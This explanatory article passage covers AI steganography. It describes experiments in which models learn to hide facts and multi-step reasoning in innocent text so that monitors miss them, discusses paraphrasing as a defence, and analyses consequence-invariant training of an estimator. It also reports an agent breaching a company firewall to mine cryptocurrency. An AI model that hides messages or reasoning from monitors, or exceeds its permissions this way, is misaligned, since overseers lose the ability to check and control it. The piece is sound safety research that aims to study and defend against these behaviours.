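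Paraphrasing worked well against an existing code. When another copy of Sol rewrote the final messages, accuracy fell from 98.8% to 45%. But when it rewrote every message from the first round onward, all three pairs tested still learned to communicate, finishing at 75%, 87.5% and 87.5% accuracy. This was a small sample, and some of the rewrites changed facts. Even so, an estimator that trains on paraphrased hypotheses is in the same position as these pairs, so overseers shouldn't judge a paraphraser only by how well it breaks an established code.

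The results varied greatly between models. With Sol as the receiver, OpenAI's Terra was almost as good a sender as Sol, while OpenAI's Luna stayed near chance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in three games out of ten. The monitor rejected 90% of the final messages from Claude Sonnet 5.

It is harder for a model to reason through hidden messages than to send a fact in one. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) compared two tasks. In one, a model hid given numbers in an innocent text. In the other, it had to carry out a calculation by hiding each intermediate result in the text and using it for the next step.

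With reinforcement learning, a mid-sized Qwen model learned to hide given numbers within about a hundred training steps. On the hidden calculation, its accuracy was still only 69% after 760 steps, where guessing would give 50%. Training on worked examples helped, but the calculation took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as hiding given numbers, and some models never learned it. Schulz and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the calculation is harder because the model has to recover the last hidden value, compute the next, hide it and write a sensible text all at once.

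The one exception was when the innocent task was to try out many ways of packing a set of items. It hardly mattered which packings the model tried, so it could use those choices to hide its calculation. GPT-5.5 was the only one of nine models to manage a 24-step calculation this way without special training. It got 92% of the answers right, compared with 46% when it had to answer immediately. A large Qwen model learned to do the same on a shorter calculation, even though training rewarded only its final answer.

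A theory generator also makes many choices that hardly matter to the visible task, such as which three of 20 lakes to cite. A single hypothesis may contain too few of these choices for a long calculation, but a series contains more. Schulz and colleagues also applied their strongest training methods only to models below the frontier, and the more capable model in each setting was the one that succeeded. Based on these results, a generator is for now much more likely to leak a fact than to secretly work out a plan across its hypotheses.

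### Would a generator have a reason to send anything?

Dineen and colleagues gave their models a reason to use the channel by scoring them on the secret. The nonprofit LawZero argues in *Goals Without Authors* that models can also acquire goals that nobody specified, which it calls implicit agency. A language model first learns to imitate text by people who have goals, and reinforcement learning then trains it to pursue goals more coherently. LawZero cites a report by Alibaba researchers that one of their agents opened a route through the company's firewall and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency.

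LawZero's remedy is a property of training called consequence-invariance. Fornasiere and colleagues described it in March 2026 as cutting off any training signal about the effects of the estimator's predictions. If the training signal doesn't depend on whether a prediction led to a good or a bad outcome, the estimator can't learn from it to aim for either.

Bengio and colleagues gave a formal definition in July. Suppose a published forecast might lead either of two neighbouring towns to restrict fertiliser, and that the two futures are equally likely beforehand and alike in every other way. A shuffle, σ, swaps them. More generally, a shuffle rearranges possible futures but leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged. If Q is the estimator, σQ is the same estimator with the futures relabelled. The training loss J, which measures how far the estimator is from its target, is consequence-invariant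 if

J(Q) = J(σQ)

for every such shuffle. Each training update must also be exactly as likely after the relabelling as before it. Training that rewarded the estimator for getting the first town to act would fail this test, because the swap would change the score.

The ideal Bayesian answer has the same symmetry. A real estimator makes uneven errors, especially early in training, so Bengio and colleagues require the training process to have this property, but not every estimator it produces.

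In their example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, with odds that depend partly on the published prediction. An estimator with the symmetry can't steer the number towards 5 from both sides, because any pull towards 5 must be matched by a mirror-image pull towards −5. It can still steer the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image, so the protection is limited by the symmetries of the situation.

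### What the property would mean for hidden signals

If the property holds, training can't favour a response to a hidden signal for its effects in the world, such as getting a dangerous proposal approved. But it can still favour a response that makes predictions more accurate, because that doesn't depend on any consequence of deployment. For instance, an estimator may fit the training data better if it learns to infer from the generator's clause order that the evidence is thin.

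The defence against that kind of signal is accuracy. The ideal estimator considers whether a statement is true and takes nothing from the fact that the generator chose it. If the generator brings up a statement z, the probability of an answer y to a question with context x is

P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) · P(y | x, z)

where the sum covers z being true and z being false. The result is the same for every z.

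For example, let y be a bloom in a certain lake. The generator might suggest that farmers fertilised the fields, which is 60% likely. If the chance of a bloom is 70% with fertiliser and 20% without, the answer is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 50%. Or it might suggest that the water is warm, which is 50% likely. If the chance of a bloom is 80% in warm water and 20% in cold, the answer is again 50%. But if the estimator wrongly puts the chance with fertiliser at 80%, the fertiliser statement gives 56%. The generator can then move the answer by 6 points by choosing which statement to make, even if both are reasonable to consider.

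The safety argument also depends on the prior and the data being neutral. This requires that nobody has selected the records to steer the outcome, and that the observed effects of predictions don't feed back into the same training run. Bengio and colleagues concede that consequence-invariance is difficult to test from behaviour. They argue informally that giving rewards based on consequences would violate the formal definition, but they haven't established exactly how the definition relates to a simple ban on such rewards.

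Even consequence-invariant training could produce a dangerous estimator by accident. Their theorem limits the probability of this to

C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous estimators among those with a similar training loss at the start, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The paper gives reasons to expect both to be small but no way to calculate either. The theorem also excludes harms that need only one or two errors, so it wouldn't cover a leaked yes-or-no answer.

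The guarantees apply to "a single component", the estimator. In the formal analysis, the system releases either a probability or no prediction. The full system may also return the generator's statements as an explanation, and those statements can carry a message to a reader.

Checking an untrusted generator with a neutral estimator is a reasonable defence against bad arguments, but it does little against a true, well-supported hypothesis whose choice of examples encodes a hidden answer to somebody's question.

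### Signals without intentions

A generator doesn't need a goal to send a signal. In the loan experiment, rewarding correct decisions was enough to make a model's summaries convey nationality. That reward came from comparing decisions with fixed answers, not from anything that happened after deployment. A training process could therefore comply with LawZero's ban on rewarding consequences and still produce such a signal. Subliminal learning doesn't need a reward, since the student only imitates the teacher's text.

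Reward favours such a signal only if it gives the estimator useful information it doesn't already have. Overseers could weaken this incentive by giving the generator and the estimator the same records. Even then, the generator might do more computation than the estimator and pass on the result through its choices.

They could also stop rewarding the generator for the accuracy of the estimator's final answer. But the generator's main job is to propose statements that improve that answer, so this would probably make it worse at its job. If the reward includes accuracy, it is the same whether a statement helps because of what it claims or because the estimator has learned what the generator's choices mean.
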